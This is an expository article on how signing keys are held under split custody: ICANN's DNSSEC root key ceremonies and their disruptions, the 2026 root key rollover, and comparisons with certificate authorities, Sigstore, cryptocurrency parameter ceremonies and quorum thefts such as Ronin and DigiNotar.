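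IANA could save money by signing keys for a longer period at each session. In April 2020 and February 2021, it signed nine months' worth of keys in one session. But signatures made far in advance have to be kept safe until they are due, and fewer sessions would mean fewer chances to discover a missing key or a broken device. Four sessions a year seems a reasonable compromise for a key this important, but a smaller organisation couldn't easily justify the same arrangements.

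The objection that the volunteers are a small circle of insiders is harder to answer. They come from the technical community that ICANN works with every day, and twenty-one people can't represent everyone who uses the internet. The committee that oversees the rules is made up of ICANN and PTI representatives, and it alone decides which changes are important enough to need public notice.

The volunteers still have some independence. They don't work for ICANN, and no contract obliges them to take part, so ICANN can't order them to attend. Five officers at each site, ten in all, could stop normal signing by staying away. Volunteers are also replaced more often than they used to be. IANA's list of ceremonies records five replacements from 2013 to 2021 and fourteen from 2022 to 2025, and ICANN now says that volunteers serve limited terms. This turnover makes it less likely that the same few people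 will control access for decades, but newcomers from the same professional circles may be no more willing than their predecessors to refuse a request from ICANN.

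## How the root key arrangements have held up since 2010

The volunteers can restrain ICANN only if it cannot use the root key without them, which is the case in a normal quarter. But since 2010 a broken lock, a pandemic and a discontinued product have disrupted the routine, and IANA's emergency rules allow staff to depart further from it than they have ever needed to.

### The lock that failed

IANA planned to hold Ceremony 40 in El Segundo on 12 February 2020. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance found that a mechanism protecting one of the safes had failed, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). Repairs began on Friday 14 February, and IANA hoped to hold the ceremony at 18:00 UTC on Saturday. Four hours after that time, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and workers were fitting a new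 lock. The ceremony took place on 16 February UTC, four days late.

Nobody's internet service suffered. The ceremony was to approve keys for April to June, so IANA still had about six weeks to hold it. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to Culpeper, which has a complete replica of the facility, but it would then have needed that site's officers.

The officers' threshold did not help here, because the failed lock kept everyone from reaching the equipment. ICANN's second site and its practice of signing well before the deadline protected it against this kind of fault.

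### Signing during the pandemic

Two months later, the difficulty was getting people to the ceremony. For Ceremony 41, on 23 April 2020, four officers, one more than the threshold requires, sent in the keys to their deposit boxes, and staff stood in for them. The participants then signed key sets for three quarters at once, enough to last until March 2021.

IANA had added the rules for this only 16 days before the ceremony. According to the change log of its disaster recovery procedure, it added a scenario for long disruptions on 7 April. Under that scenario, staff estimate how long the disruption will last, and ICANN's and PTI's executives approve a plan for making extra signatures. The committee that oversees the rules only has to be notified. In November 2020, IANA added a step for storing the extra signatures securely and specified who in management must approve emergency operations.

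The next ceremony, in February 2021, again covered three calendar quarters. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists no other ceremony until October 2021, so two ceremonies took the place of six. Wessels and Arends (2026), of Verisign and ICANN respectively, write that remote attendance replaced in-person ceremonies and that normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022.

The officers had agreed to this, so it was quite different from a break-in. But an officer in the room can refuse to hand over a credential if something looks wrong. Once the four had sent their keys, they could object but had nothing left to withhold. Signing nine months of key sets in one session also left fewer later chances for anyone to refuse. Temporarily giving ICANN's staff the officers' share of control kept the domain name system working when few people could travel.

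### When the manufacturer left the market

IANA generated KSK-2023, a successor to the root key, on 27 April 2023 and copied it to the second site in July, but never used it. The maker of its Keyper HSMs was leaving the business, and, as Wessels and Arends explain, a key generated then would have stayed in use after support for the hardware ended. The devices couldn't export keys to another vendor's HSMs, so IANA abandoned KSK-2023 and bought devices from Thales. It generated the replacement, KSK-2024, in them on 26 April 2024.

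The key then in use, KSK-2017, could not move either, so IANA had to keep it in the old devices until resolvers were ready for a new key. According to IANA's list of ceremonies, three more HSMs from the old numbered series went into service between November 2023 and February 2024, presumably to keep KSK-2017 usable in the meantime.

The shortage of suitable devices also affected the security requirements. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) refers to the "diminishing availability" of devices certified under older standards and says that accepting FIPS 140-3 level 3 devices gave IANA more vendors to choose from. This change may weaken physical protection.

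No arrangement of shares or officers would have prevented this, because even seven honest officers and seven honest share holders could only have restored KSK-2023 to another Keyper. IANA lost a year, but it had enough warning and enough working devices to avoid losing a key that people relied on.

### What the emergency rules allow

The procedure IANA reissued in October 2025 covers three kinds of disaster: IANA can't sign before the existing signatures expire, someone has stolen or worked out the private key, or every HSM that holds the key has failed. The October edition changed only the version number and dates. Most of its scenarios date from the April 2020 revision.

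The response to each kind of disaster depends on who and what is still available. The last column of the table depends on whether the old key is still used for signing.

| Situation | What IANA does | Do resolvers need a new trust anchor? |
|---|---|---|
| Officers can't attend, but a facility is open | Reschedules, uses box keys that officers send in, or drills the boxes | No |
| Both facilities are closed | Creates a temporary KSK in an HSM elsewhere | Yes |
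| A long disruption seems likely | Signs for several quarters in advance | No |
| Someone has stolen the KSK | Destroys the old key if possible and creates a new one | Yes |
| All HSMs have failed, but a backup and enough share holders are available | Restores the KSK to another HSM | No |
| All HSMs have failed and the share holders are unavailable | Creates a temporary KSK | Yes |

Staff may drill the boxes only as a last resort, when there is no time to choose another date and they can't open the boxes with physical keys. They must first tell the officers that a ceremony is necessary. They film the event, create attestations, and still compare hashes with Verisign before signing. When enough officers can travel again, IANA holds an extra ceremony to sign a fresh request and hand out new box keys.

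If both facilities are closed, staff can generate a temporary KSK elsewhere, on film. They use a ceremony script as a reference, but the procedure doesn't require three officers to take part, and it doesn't specify where the HSM should come from.

The temporary key would be easy to make, but resolvers would have no reason to trust it. The old KSK would be out of reach, so IANA couldn't use it to authenticate the new key. IANA would publish and announce the new trust anchor, and resolver operators worldwide would have to install it by hand or wait for a software update. As the old signatures expired, resolvers without the new trust anchor would begin to reject answers. The quickest way for an operator to restore service would be to stop checking signatures. Once a facility reopened, IANA would generate a permanent KSK, and resolvers would have to change trust anchors again.

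### What three officers can and cannot prevent

The thresholds for activating an HSM and for decrypting a backup are technical barriers against outside thieves, and they work even if nobody notices the theft.

Metal doors separate ICANN from the root key. The officers' credentials stay in ICANN's own building and have no secret PINs, so staff who drill open three credential boxes have everything the HSM requires. The resulting signatures look the same as those from a normal ceremony.

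The rules make such an act visible by requiring a film, attestations and a message to the officers, but a management that intended to misuse the key would presumably skip these steps. The officers might then find a damaged box or an unfamiliar bag on their next visit, which could be about six months later because the ceremonies alternate between sites. The officers therefore can't prevent ICANN from using the key, but they make it hard to do so secretly for long. The earlier estimate of a 0.38% chance that three of seven officers are dishonest applies only if ICANN leaves the boxes alone.

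ICANN could make the officers' veto much stronger by letting them take their credentials home, or by giving each card a secret PIN. The events of 2020 are the best argument against this. If five officers had been unreachable and had their credentials with them, ICANN could not have used the KSK at that site. A failure to sign with the root key affects everyone who uses a validating resolver (one that checks signatures), whereas ICANN could secretly misuse the key only through a conspiracy in an organisation that the public watches fairly closely. Someone more worried about ICANN, or about a government that can give it orders, would reasonably prefer the stronger veto.

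Staff who drill open a safe still can't make resolvers trust a different key, because thousands of operators and software makers decide which key resolvers trust. Planned replacements are so slow for the same reason.

### How resolvers learn a new root key

Most resolvers can learn a new root key automatically, using a method in the internet standard RFC 5011 that relies on a signature made with the old key.

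1. IANA adds the new public key to the root's published set of keys. The old KSK signs the set.
2. A resolver checks the signature with its existing trust anchor, notices the new key and starts a timer.
3. If the new key is still there after 30 days, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors. The wait is longer if the first set containing the key had a caching time of more than 30 days.
4. At a later date, the new KSK takes over signing. The old one stays in the published set.
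5. IANA marks the old key as revoked, and resolvers that follow the standard stop trusting it. IANA later removes it from the set.

*Rolling the Root Key* (Huston, 2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose of ensuring that a resolver receives at least two valid key sets containing the new key before accepting it. The 30-day wait also obstructs thieves. Someone who has stolen the old KSK can sign a set that includes a key of their own, but a resolver that receives a genuine set during the wait will drop the false key because it is missing from that set. A thief can still succeed by controlling everything the resolver receives throughout the wait.

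The old key also has to sign its own revocation, so IANA can't revoke a key that it has lost. A resolver that was switched off, or in a warehouse, throughout the change misses the new key's introduction and needs the new trust anchor from a software update or from its operator. Even a running resolver will fail to pick up the new key if it lacks permission to write to the directory where it stores its trust anchors, one of the faults that Wessels and Arends advise administrators to look for.

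### The postponement of 2017

ICANN first planned to replace the root key in October 2017. A few months before then, Verisign and ICANN began to examine a new kind of data, the reports that resolvers send to the root servers about which root keys they trust. Some reports showed only the old key. Others named keys that had never existed at the root, and some sources reported the new key and then only the old one. Wessels and Arends suggest that several resolvers might have been sharing an address.

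ICANN could not tell how many users would lose service, so it postponed the change for a year. ICANN and Verisign used the extra time to contact some software developers who had neglected to include the new key in their code and some operators who were apparently not using it. KSK-2017 took over on 11 October 2018 with few disruptions. Wessels and Arends attribute the disruptions to poor preparation and configuration, not to a fault in the mechanism.

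The smooth result doesn't show whether the delay was necessary. The change might have gone nearly as well in 2017, or it might have gone well in 2018 because of the year of phone calls and software fixes. ICANN could wait because nobody had stolen the old key and using it for another year added little risk. After a theft, ICANN would have had to act on the same confusing data within days.

Resolvers take even longer to drop old keys than to adopt new ones. IANA revoked the first root key, KSK-2010, in January 2019, but about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted it in July 2026. Huston thinks some operating systems may still include it in their software updates. Anyone who had a copy of the private key might still be able to deceive some of those resolvers, so IANA's deletion of it from both sites in 2019 still protects their users.

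### The change of October 2026

IANA had intended to replace KSK-2017 much sooner. Preparations for a change in 2021 stopped because the volunteers couldn't travel, according to a timeline that Arends presented to the Finnish network operators' group NOG.fi. The abandoned key then delayed the replacement by another year. KSK-2024 appeared in the root's key set on 11 January 2025 and took over on 11 October 2026, exactly eight years after KSK-2017 did.

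Resolvers' reports were much clearer than in 2017. The share of resolvers that trusted the new key rose steeply in February 2025, when the 30-day timers ran out, and exceeded 95% after about 500 days. The curve closely matched that of the previous key change. ICANN nevertheless warned in July 2026 that networks whose resolvers lacked the new key would suffer "total DNS resolution failures".

A percentage of resolvers is hard to translate into a number of people, because one resolver may serve millions and another only a laptop. APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, tried to measure users directly. Its test, which Huston describes in three parts, uses online advertisements to make a visitor's browser look up a series of specially constructed names.

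- The first name has an invalid signature. If the browser reaches the web address anyway, at least one of the user's resolvers doesn't check signatures, and APNIC leaves that user out.
- Two more names ask about KSK-2017. A resolver that supports the test answers one of them if it trusts the key and the other if it doesn't. Since every working validating resolver trusted KSK-2017 at the time, the pair showed which resolvers supported the test.
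- A similar name asks about KSK-2024.

In April 2026, this method suggested that only 17% of users behind validating resolvers had a resolver that trusted the new key. That was slightly less than half of the users whose resolvers seemed to support the test, and Huston called the result improbable. On 20 April, APNIC added a name that should resolve only if the resolver did *not* trust KSK-2024. After this change, 12% of users appeared to have a resolver that trusted the key and 7% appeared to have one that didn't. The results for the rest were unclear.

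Huston's main explanation is that the test relies on failed lookups. When a lookup fails, the user's device often queries another resolver, which may not support the test and may return the address. Adding an extra name to the test also seemed to make more browsers stop before finishing it. The April figures are therefore poor evidence that millions of people were about to lose service, but they show how little of the system outsiders can observe.

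APNIC's figures from before the changeover showed that only about 2% of 13,700 networks distrusted the new key, but resolvers serving about 60 million users were at risk. One operator, Telenor Bulgaria, stopped validating. When an operator does this, its customers can still reach websites, but their resolver no longer protects them from forged answers.

ICANN published a brief account four days after the change. According to the summary in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, the change had gone as planned, ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was assessing them, and monitoring would continue.

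Public reports from the first days suggest that the root key change caused no large failure. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported that Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers were working, and that nobody had reported a problem on one of the main operator mailing lists by Tuesday morning. An administrator described mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu that could no longer look up signed domains, leaving emails stuck. The owner of an ASUS router reported that its firmware contained only the old key. Resolvers could cache the old key set for up to two days, so some failures would have appeared late.

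ICANN's account and APNIC's warning can both be true. APNIC counted people whose resolvers seemed unprepared, but some of those resolvers may have received the key in time or had a working alternative. ICANN reported that its own part had gone to schedule. Neither organization measured how many people lost service. An operator that turns off validation may never be counted as a failure, even though its users have lost the protection the root key provides.

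### The next key and a new algorithm

IANA plans to revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root's key set on 22 March. Its ceremony calendar lists deletion of the private key for 29 April. The next day, participants are due to generate KSK-2027 and introduce six new HSMs.

IANA aims to change the key every three years and to keep each new key on standby for about two years before it signs. A standby key that resolvers already trust would let IANA replace a stolen key much faster. While KSK-2024 was on standby, IANA kept it in a different manufacturer's devices, so a flaw in the Keypers alone would not have exposed both it and the active key. After KSK-2017 is revoked, IANA will have no trusted standby key until resolvers have learned the next one.

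The 2026 change kept RSA as the signature algorithm, but the next one will replace it with ECDSA, a scheme with much shorter signatures that many top-level domains already use. ICANN proposed the move in February 2026 and confirmed in its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) that it would proceed as proposed. It expects to generate the first ECDSA root key in the second quarter of 2027, which matches the date for KSK-2027, and to finish destroying the old RSA key in 2030.

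For about two years in between, the root's data will carry both kinds of signature. This makes responses longer, and long responses often have to be resent over a slower type of connection. To save space, Verisign will shorten its RSA zone signing keys from 2048 to 1536 bits for roughly three years. Several commenters objected that this reduces the keys' strength from about 112 bits to 90–96, which would make an attack at least 65,000 times easier. ICANN replied that each key is exposed for only about 110 days, too short a time to break one with present capabilities. Its security advisory committee accepted the shorter keys but wanted an independent estimate of the cost of such an attack.

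The same committee asked why the overlap should last two years when RFC 5011 requires 30 days, and suggested ending it once enough resolvers reported the new key. ICANN answered that some operators install trust anchors by hand or wait for their software supplier to provide them. It also distrusts resolvers' reports as a basis for ending the overlap, because after the 2018 change they showed reliance on the old key falling and then slowly rising again.

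At each ceremony, IANA will prepare separate sets of signatures for moving forward, staying put or going back, as it did at Ceremony 62. One commenter called the unused sets "cryptographic stockpiling", and another worried that someone might replay an old set after the root had moved on. ICANN says that preparing alternatives is existing practice, and has taken the concern about replay "under advisement". IANA cannot go back once it has revoked the RSA key, because a revoked key must not reappear as valid.

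A large quantum computer could break both RSA and ECDSA. Huston considers such a machine unlikely within five years, but each of the first two root keys was used for signing for about eight years. If the ECDSA key is used for as long, ICANN may have to start introducing a quantum-resistant successor, with much larger keys and signatures, during that time.

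## Ceremonies for certificates, software updates and shared cryptographic parameters

ICANN films its ceremonies and gives outsiders roles in them largely because operators worldwide had to decide whether to trust its key. Other organisations have fewer people to convince, or use their secrets differently, and they divide custody in other ways.

### Certificate authorities

A certification authority (CA) mainly has to satisfy the few companies that decide which roots browsers and operating systems trust. Those companies and the CAs agree on common rules through the CA/Browser Forum. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* require a CA to write and follow a script when it generates a root key. Either a qualified auditor must watch, or the CA must film the whole session. Either way, an auditor must then report on whether the CA followed its ceremony and on the controls that protected the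 key.

The CA must generate the key in a physically secured place, under multiple-person control and split knowledge, and keep it in a certified device. Certification to FIPS 140-2 level 3 is enough, whereas IANA requires level 4 under that edition. The root certificate is valid for about 8 to 25 years. Its key may not sign website certificates, but it can sign certificates for subordinate CA keys, which do the daily signing, much as the KSK signs a ZSK.

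The rules are much less specific about what happens after the ceremony. Only trusted staff may back up, store or recover the key, using at least dual control. The document's sections on m-of-n control and activation of private keys are empty. Each CA therefore chooses its own threshold, and two employees may be enough. The rules don't require an outsider to hold anything the CA needs to sign, so managers who wanted to misuse the root would have to persuade or replace only their own staff.

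Many of the auditors use WebTrust, a set of criteria from CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, to examine how the CA generates, stores, backs up and destroys its keys, and whether its practice matches its published policies. The CA must show its auditor the records of each of these events, and keep those records for at least two years after it has destroyed the key and the last CA certificate for that key has expired or been revoked.

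The rules allow a certificate authority (CA) to broadcast its key ceremony but require it to provide evidence only to auditors. Auditors can also ask for the CA's continuity plan and its plan for revoking certificates in bulk, but the CA doesn't have to publish either. Footage of the ceremony could help a burglar by showing the building, the equipment and the staff who hold credentials. ICANN accepts that risk, but a commercial CA presumably has less to gain from publicity, since browser makers accept an auditor's report and users don't choose which roots to install.

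Outsiders can watch what a certificate authority (CA) issues, because the main browsers expect website certificates to appear in public logs, where a domain's owner can search for certificates that they never requested. Browser makers can also remove a CA's root certificate in an update, as they did after the 2011 breach of the Dutch CA DigiNotar, and the CA's customers can then buy certificates elsewhere. This makes any single CA's root easier to replace than the domain name system's root key. But browsers trust many roots, and most of these can vouch for any website, so even a careful CA can't protect its customers from certificates that another CA carelessly issues.

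### A root file that expires

Replacing a key holder under a multisignature rule normally means giving every device a new list of keys. The Update Framework, a design for software update systems, puts that list in a signed file that devices can download. The framework is meant to limit the damage when someone steals a key.

The root file lists each role's public keys and the number of signatures that role needs. A client, the program that checks updates, comes with a copy of the root file as its trust anchor. As The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains, every signed file has an expiry date, and a client can refuse files older than those it has already seen. An attacker therefore can't keep a victim on an old version indefinitely by blocking new ones.

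Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, protects its keys in this way. A developer logs in with an account at a company such as Google or GitHub, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the software, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Clients use the root file to verify the keys of the certificate service and the log. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, an attacker who controlled the root could impersonate both services. If the attacker could also intercept downloads, victims would accept any software. Monitors might notice the attack, but Sigstore's administrators couldn't recover without regaining control of the root.

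Five people hold the root keys, and any three can sign. Dan Lorenc's *A New Kind of Trust Root* named the first five in 2021: two from Red Hat and one each from Google, New York University and Purdue University. No employer had a quorum, though Red Hat's two needed only one more person. This balance can shift when keyholders change jobs, even if no keys change hands. By March 2024, Bob Callaway, originally one of the two from Red Hat, was signing off changes from a Google address. Lorenc, originally the keyholder from Google, had by then moved to another company. If he had stayed, Google would have employed two of the five.

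### One root signing, and a change of holder

Sigstore's holders don't meet. Each has a private key on a small USB device and signs at their own computer. Sigstore's *root-signing* divides the ceremony into rounds:

1. The holders add their public keys, and the organiser prepares the new files.
2. The holders sign the root file and a second file that lists the keys of Sigstore's services.
3. Keys in an online service automatically sign two short-lived files, which show clients that everything is current.
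4. The organiser publishes the result.

Sigstore's *Merge ceremony branch ceremony/2024-03-12 into main* (2024) records a signing that produced version 9 of the root file, valid until 12 September 2024. All five key holders submitted changes, presumably containing their signatures, although three signatures would have been enough.

The next day a developer tested the files with a client that had only version 5. The client downloaded versions 6 to 9, requested version 10, which did not exist, and used version 9. *The Update Framework Specification* (Cappos, Kuppusamy and Lock, 2026) requires both the old and new keys to sign the new file when the root keys change. A client can then check each version with the keys it already trusts before it accepts the new ones.

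A computer that has spent two years in a warehouse can catch up in this way, whereas a resolver that missed the introduction of a new KSK needs outside help. But a client with version 5 still trusts the keys listed in version 5, so someone who had stolen three of those keys and controlled what the client downloaded could give it a false version 6. Former holders therefore need to destroy their old keys.

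In July 2022 Joshua Lock replaced Luke Hinds as a holder. To make such a change, the organiser removes one public key from the draft list and adds another. The four remaining holders are on both lists, so signatures from any three of them meet both the old and new thresholds. The departing holder doesn't have to cooperate, which matters if they have lost their device or fallen out with the others.

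The expiry date also gives the holders a deadline. If they had not signed again by September 2024, clients that follow the specification would have refused further updates. Three holders who refuse to sign or lose their devices can therefore halt the system within months. Sigstore tells holders to expect two or three signings a year, and to take their device on long trips or warn the others that they will be without it. Regular signing at least reveals a lost key while enough other keys remain to replace it.

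Changing the root file can also cause problems for older software, even when every signature is valid. Sigstore's *New TUF Trust Root and Client Compatibility* warned that versions of the project's main signing program from before August 2023 could not load a planned root file because it used a newer format.

Outsiders can see which keys signed each version and exactly what changed, which is more than they can learn from a single KSK signature. But nobody films the holders at their desks or inspects where they keep their devices, so outsiders can't tell whether a holder read the file before signing or whether a thief was using the device.

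### Secrets that everyone should destroy

Some cryptographic systems need a secret only once, to produce a set of public numbers called parameters. The digital currency Zcash uses such parameters in proofs that a payment is valid, which don't reveal the amount. Anyone who knew the secret used to produce the parameters could forge proofs and create counterfeit coins. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* compares the process to generating a key pair, keeping the public key and destroying the private key, which the company calls "toxic waste".

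One trusted person could generate the parameters and delete the secret, but NCC Group's *Security considerations of zk-SNARK parameter multi-party computation* points out that the money at stake gives that person a reason to cheat. In a parameter ceremony, each participant instead contributes a secret random number, and an attacker needs all of these numbers to reconstruct the secret.

Ethereum, another digital currency network, held such a ceremony in 2023 to create parameters for KZG, a method named after its three inventors. Ethereum uses KZG for short proofs about large blocks of data. The parameters include g<sup>τ</sup>, g<sup>τ²</sup>, g<sup>τ³</sup> and so on, where τ (tau) is the secret. Each participant picks a random number u, raises the first value to the power u, the second to the power u² and so on, and passes on the results. These have the same form as before, with uτ in place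 of τ. The participant then deletes u.

Using the small numbers from the earlier example of Feldman's scheme, suppose that three participants pick 3, 10 and 7. The first value starts at 15 and becomes 265, then 83, then 121. The final secret is 3 × 10 × 7 = 210, or 24 modulo 31, but nobody has computed it. If the first and third participants share their numbers, they know only that the secret is 21 times a number they don't have. To find that number from the published values, they would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem.

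Participants must also show that they built on the previous values. Otherwise, the last participant could discard the earlier contributions and start again with a secret of their own.

Zcash's ceremony of October 2016 had only six participants. *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) explains that the protocol was very complex and needed many rounds of communication, while later designs could include hundreds of people. Each of the six bought a new computer, removed its radios before switching it on and never connected it to a network. Participants carried messages to these computers on write-once DVDs. If someone later finds a flaw in one of the DVD drives, investigators can search the discs for data that exploited it. The company behind Zcash published a chain of hashes of all the messages so nobody could alter the record without detection.

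One of the six was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had been sceptical of the plan. In an account of the ceremony, Todd stressed that participants might leak their secrets unwillingly if an attacker broke into their machines. He later took the account down because of questions about the deterministic builds, which let people check that a program comes from its published source code. Those questions matter because a fault in shared software could expose all six participants' secrets at once, even if everyone was honest.

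Electric Coin Company concedes that it can't prove to outsiders that the six participants didn't collude and stage the whole event, including the video footage. Zcash hides payment amounts, so counterfeiting might also go unnoticed. The company's founder therefore proposed a later upgrade to let the public measure the total number of coins.

Ethereum's ceremony was open to almost anyone. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) counted 141,416 contributions over 208 days. To limit spam, participants had to log in with a GitHub account or with an Ethereum address with a minimum number of past transactions, which varied from 3 to 128. Many contributions still came from linked addresses under one person's control. These false identities do no harm as long as one honest participant also contributes, whereas in a 3-of-5 scheme one person with three identities would have a quorum.

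The organisers took several steps to avoid a fault common to many contributions. Participants could choose among programs written by different people in different languages. Most of the fourteen special contributions used unusual sources of randomness, including a satellite, a chemical explosion and a marble machine. Two of the fourteen came from separately written programs. Two firms audited parts of the system.

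Anyone can download the 242 MB transcript and check that each contribution built correctly on the one before, but they can't tell from it whether anyone deleted their number. A participant has better evidence than any observer. If they destroyed their own number, and their computer and software worked properly, they don't have to trust any other participant.

### Why this cannot protect a key that must sign again

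A parameter ceremony is in effect an n-of-n split, like the XOR split, so losing one piece destroys the secret. This would be a serious weakness in a signing key, but a parameter ceremony is meant to destroy the secret, since the public numbers still work without it.

The key signing key (KSK) has to sign a new set of keys every quarter. If one honest participant had deleted an essential piece of the KSK in 2024, nobody could have signed with it in October 2026. An m-of-n threshold avoids this because signing requires only m of the n shares, but any group that can sign a genuine file can also sign a false one.

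Distributed key generation also needs only one honest random contribution, so that part of the method works for a signing root. But the holders must keep their shares afterwards, and a dishonest quorum can misuse them.

| Design | Parties needed to abuse the key or secret | Parties able to block | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | As few as two employees, depending on the CA's own threshold | The CA's management, or browser makers by removing the root | Usually audit reports and logged certificates, but not the ceremony |
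| Sigstore's root | Three of five keyholders | Three of five keyholders | Which keys signed each version, and what changed |
| Parameter ceremony | Every participant | For Zcash, any of the six during the ceremony; for Ethereum, whoever ran the coordinating server; nobody afterwards | The published record of contributions, but not whether anyone deleted their secret |

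## Choosing the threshold, and how quorums fail

Sigstore lets any three of its five keyholders sign. ICANN lets any three of the seven crypto officers at a site activate its devices, but requires five of seven share holders to restore a backup. Raising the threshold makes misuse harder but makes it more likely that absences or refusals will stop a signature. A simple probability model gives a first estimate of both risks, but several large thefts show that such estimates can be badly wrong.

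### The binomial model

Suppose that over some period an attacker has the same chance, p, of gaining control of each of n holders, and that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others. The chance that exactly j holders fall is then

C(n, j) × p<sup>j</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−j</sup>,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of j heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Misuse takes at least m holders, so its probability is the sum of these terms from j = m to n. For the chance of a blocked signature, p becomes the probability that a holder is unavailable, and the sum starts at n − m + 1.

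ICANN assumes that 5% of people are dishonest. If p is set to 5%, the chance that exactly three of seven holders are compromised is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or 0.36%. Adding the chances for four to seven holders gives a 0.38% chance that at least three are compromised. The last column of the table assumes that each holder is unavailable 10% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of misuse | Chance of a blocked signature |
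|---|---|---|
| 2-of-7 | 4.4% | 0.0006% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.018% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.27% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 6-of-7 | 0.00001% | 15% |

The best choice depends on how much harm each failure does. If misuse and a blocked signature are equally bad, 4-of-7 has the lowest total risk. A 5-of-7 rule is better if misuse would do more than about 120 times as much harm as a blocked signature. That is plausible for a signing root, since a missed ceremony may only have to be rescheduled and the travel rebooked. ICANN presumably accepts 3-of-7 for routine signing because a thief would also have to get past its staff.

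Nobody knows the true value of p, and the results depend heavily on it. Doubling p to 10% makes misuse about seven times as likely under a 3-of-7 rule and about thirty times as likely under a 5-of-7 rule.

The model also makes larger groups look safer against both misuse and blocked signatures. Going from 4-of-7 to 7-of-13 lowers the chance of misuse to 0.0001% and the chance of a blocked signature to 0.01%. With a 100-of-150 rule, the chance of misuse would be less than one in 10<sup>90</sup>. Chainflip, a currency exchange network, had that rule in November 2026, when a thief obtained enough shares to empty two of its vaults.

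### When one event reaches every holder

In a common-cause failure, one event defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an event that compromises all seven holders, such as the discovery of a flaw in software they share, an order from their common employer or a new law. The chance of misuse is then 1.37% under a 3-of-7 rule and just over 1% under a 5-of-7 rule. Raising the threshold from three to five therefore removes only about a quarter of the risk, whereas it made misuse about 600 times less likely when the holders were independent.

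A 1% chance of an event that makes every holder unavailable would also be larger than the 0.018% chance of a blocked signature under a 3-of-7 rule. The ordinary risk of a blocked signature exceeds 1% only under a 5-of-7 or 6-of-7 rule. The pandemic was such an event for ICANN's officers, none of whom could easily travel.

Holders are independent only to the extent that no single event can affect several of them. An owner can check this by listing each holder's employer, country, device manufacturer, software, storage place and source of information about what they sign. If m holders share an entry, whoever controls it may control a quorum. If n − m + 1 holders share one, its failure can block every signature.

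Suppliers belong on the list too. Molly White, who documents cryptocurrency failures, reports in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* that thieves emptied more than 300 cryptocurrency wallets whose hardware devices had apparently come from one reseller. Researchers who opened some of the devices found an extra chip and antenna that sent the owner's secret to the thieves. These weren't quorum wallets, but a group that bought all its devices from that reseller could have lost every key.

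Using different products reduces the risk of misuse only if the threshold is higher than the number of holders who share any one weakness. Suppose four of seven holders use one product and three use another, and each product has a separate 1% chance of a serious flaw. Under a 3-of-7 rule, a flaw in either product gives an attacker a quorum, so the chance of misuse is about 2.4%, up from 1.37% when all seven use the same product. Under a 5-of-7 rule, a flaw in just one product doesn't give an attacker a quorum, and the chance falls from 1% to about 0.17%.

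### Stolen keys

An attacker can get a quorum's approval by stealing keys, gaining power over the people who hold them, or deceiving those people about what they are signing. Raising the threshold works best when the attacker has to steal the keys one at a time.

Requiring a threshold of cards to activate a signing key doesn't stop an intruder from using the key while it is active and reachable over the network. At the Dutch certification authority DigiNotar, staff activated the signing keys in the company's HSMs with smart cards. According to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the 2011 intrusion there, some keys had apparently stayed active so that a server could automatically sign lists of revoked certificates. The intruder reached the certificate servers over the company's network and used the HSMs to sign at least 531 false certificates, without needing to steal a key or a card.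 Someone then used one of the certificates, for Google's websites, to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks.

The games company Sky Mavis ran much of Ronin, a blockchain (a ledger that a group of computers maintains together). Ronin's bridge held customers' money on Ethereum and issued matching tokens on Ronin. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of the nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. In March 2022, attackers used five validators' keys to take 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million digital dollars. White puts the loss at about $625 million.

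Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the attackers compromised one Sky Mavis employee through targeted messages and from there reached the company's four validators. The fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a community organisation, which had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period in November 2021. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

If nine independent holders each have a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least five are compromised is about 0.003%. Counting Sky Mavis's four validators as one target with a 5% risk raises this to about 1.1%, because the attacker needs only the company and any one of the other five. With the forgotten permission, the attacker needed only the company, so the chance was 5%.

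Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) called the small number of validators the root cause and said more would be added. But nine would probably have been enough if they had been independent. The alert also said the threshold had been set at five because some validators lagged behind the rest of the network. Ronin raised the threshold to eight after the theft. If each validator is independently unavailable 10% of the time, this raises the chance of a blocked withdrawal from 0.09% to about 23%. The change also let Sky Mavis, with four validators, block every withdrawal on its own.

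Chainflip had a large group of signers, unlike Ronin. *FROST Signature Scheme* states that its vault keys need 100 of 150 validators to sign. Prospective validators had to connect to the existing ones, and the attacker registered and did so on 20 November 2026. According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the attacker apparently used this connection to exploit a memory error in a networking library, which let them run code on the validators' machines and copy key shares. They then signed withdrawals outside the network and took about $12.6 million, nearly everything in the two vaults. The investigation is continuing, but if this account is right, one flaw gave the attacker access to enough machines for a quorum, so the number of validators gave little protection.

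### Captured holders

A captured holder still has the key and knows what they are signing, but acts for someone else. An employer might threaten to dismiss them, a court might order them to sign, or an attacker might pay them. Sky Mavis's management could presumably have directed its four validators without a break-in. Holders in different countries and organisations are harder to capture together, although a government may be able to pressure people abroad through their employer or family.

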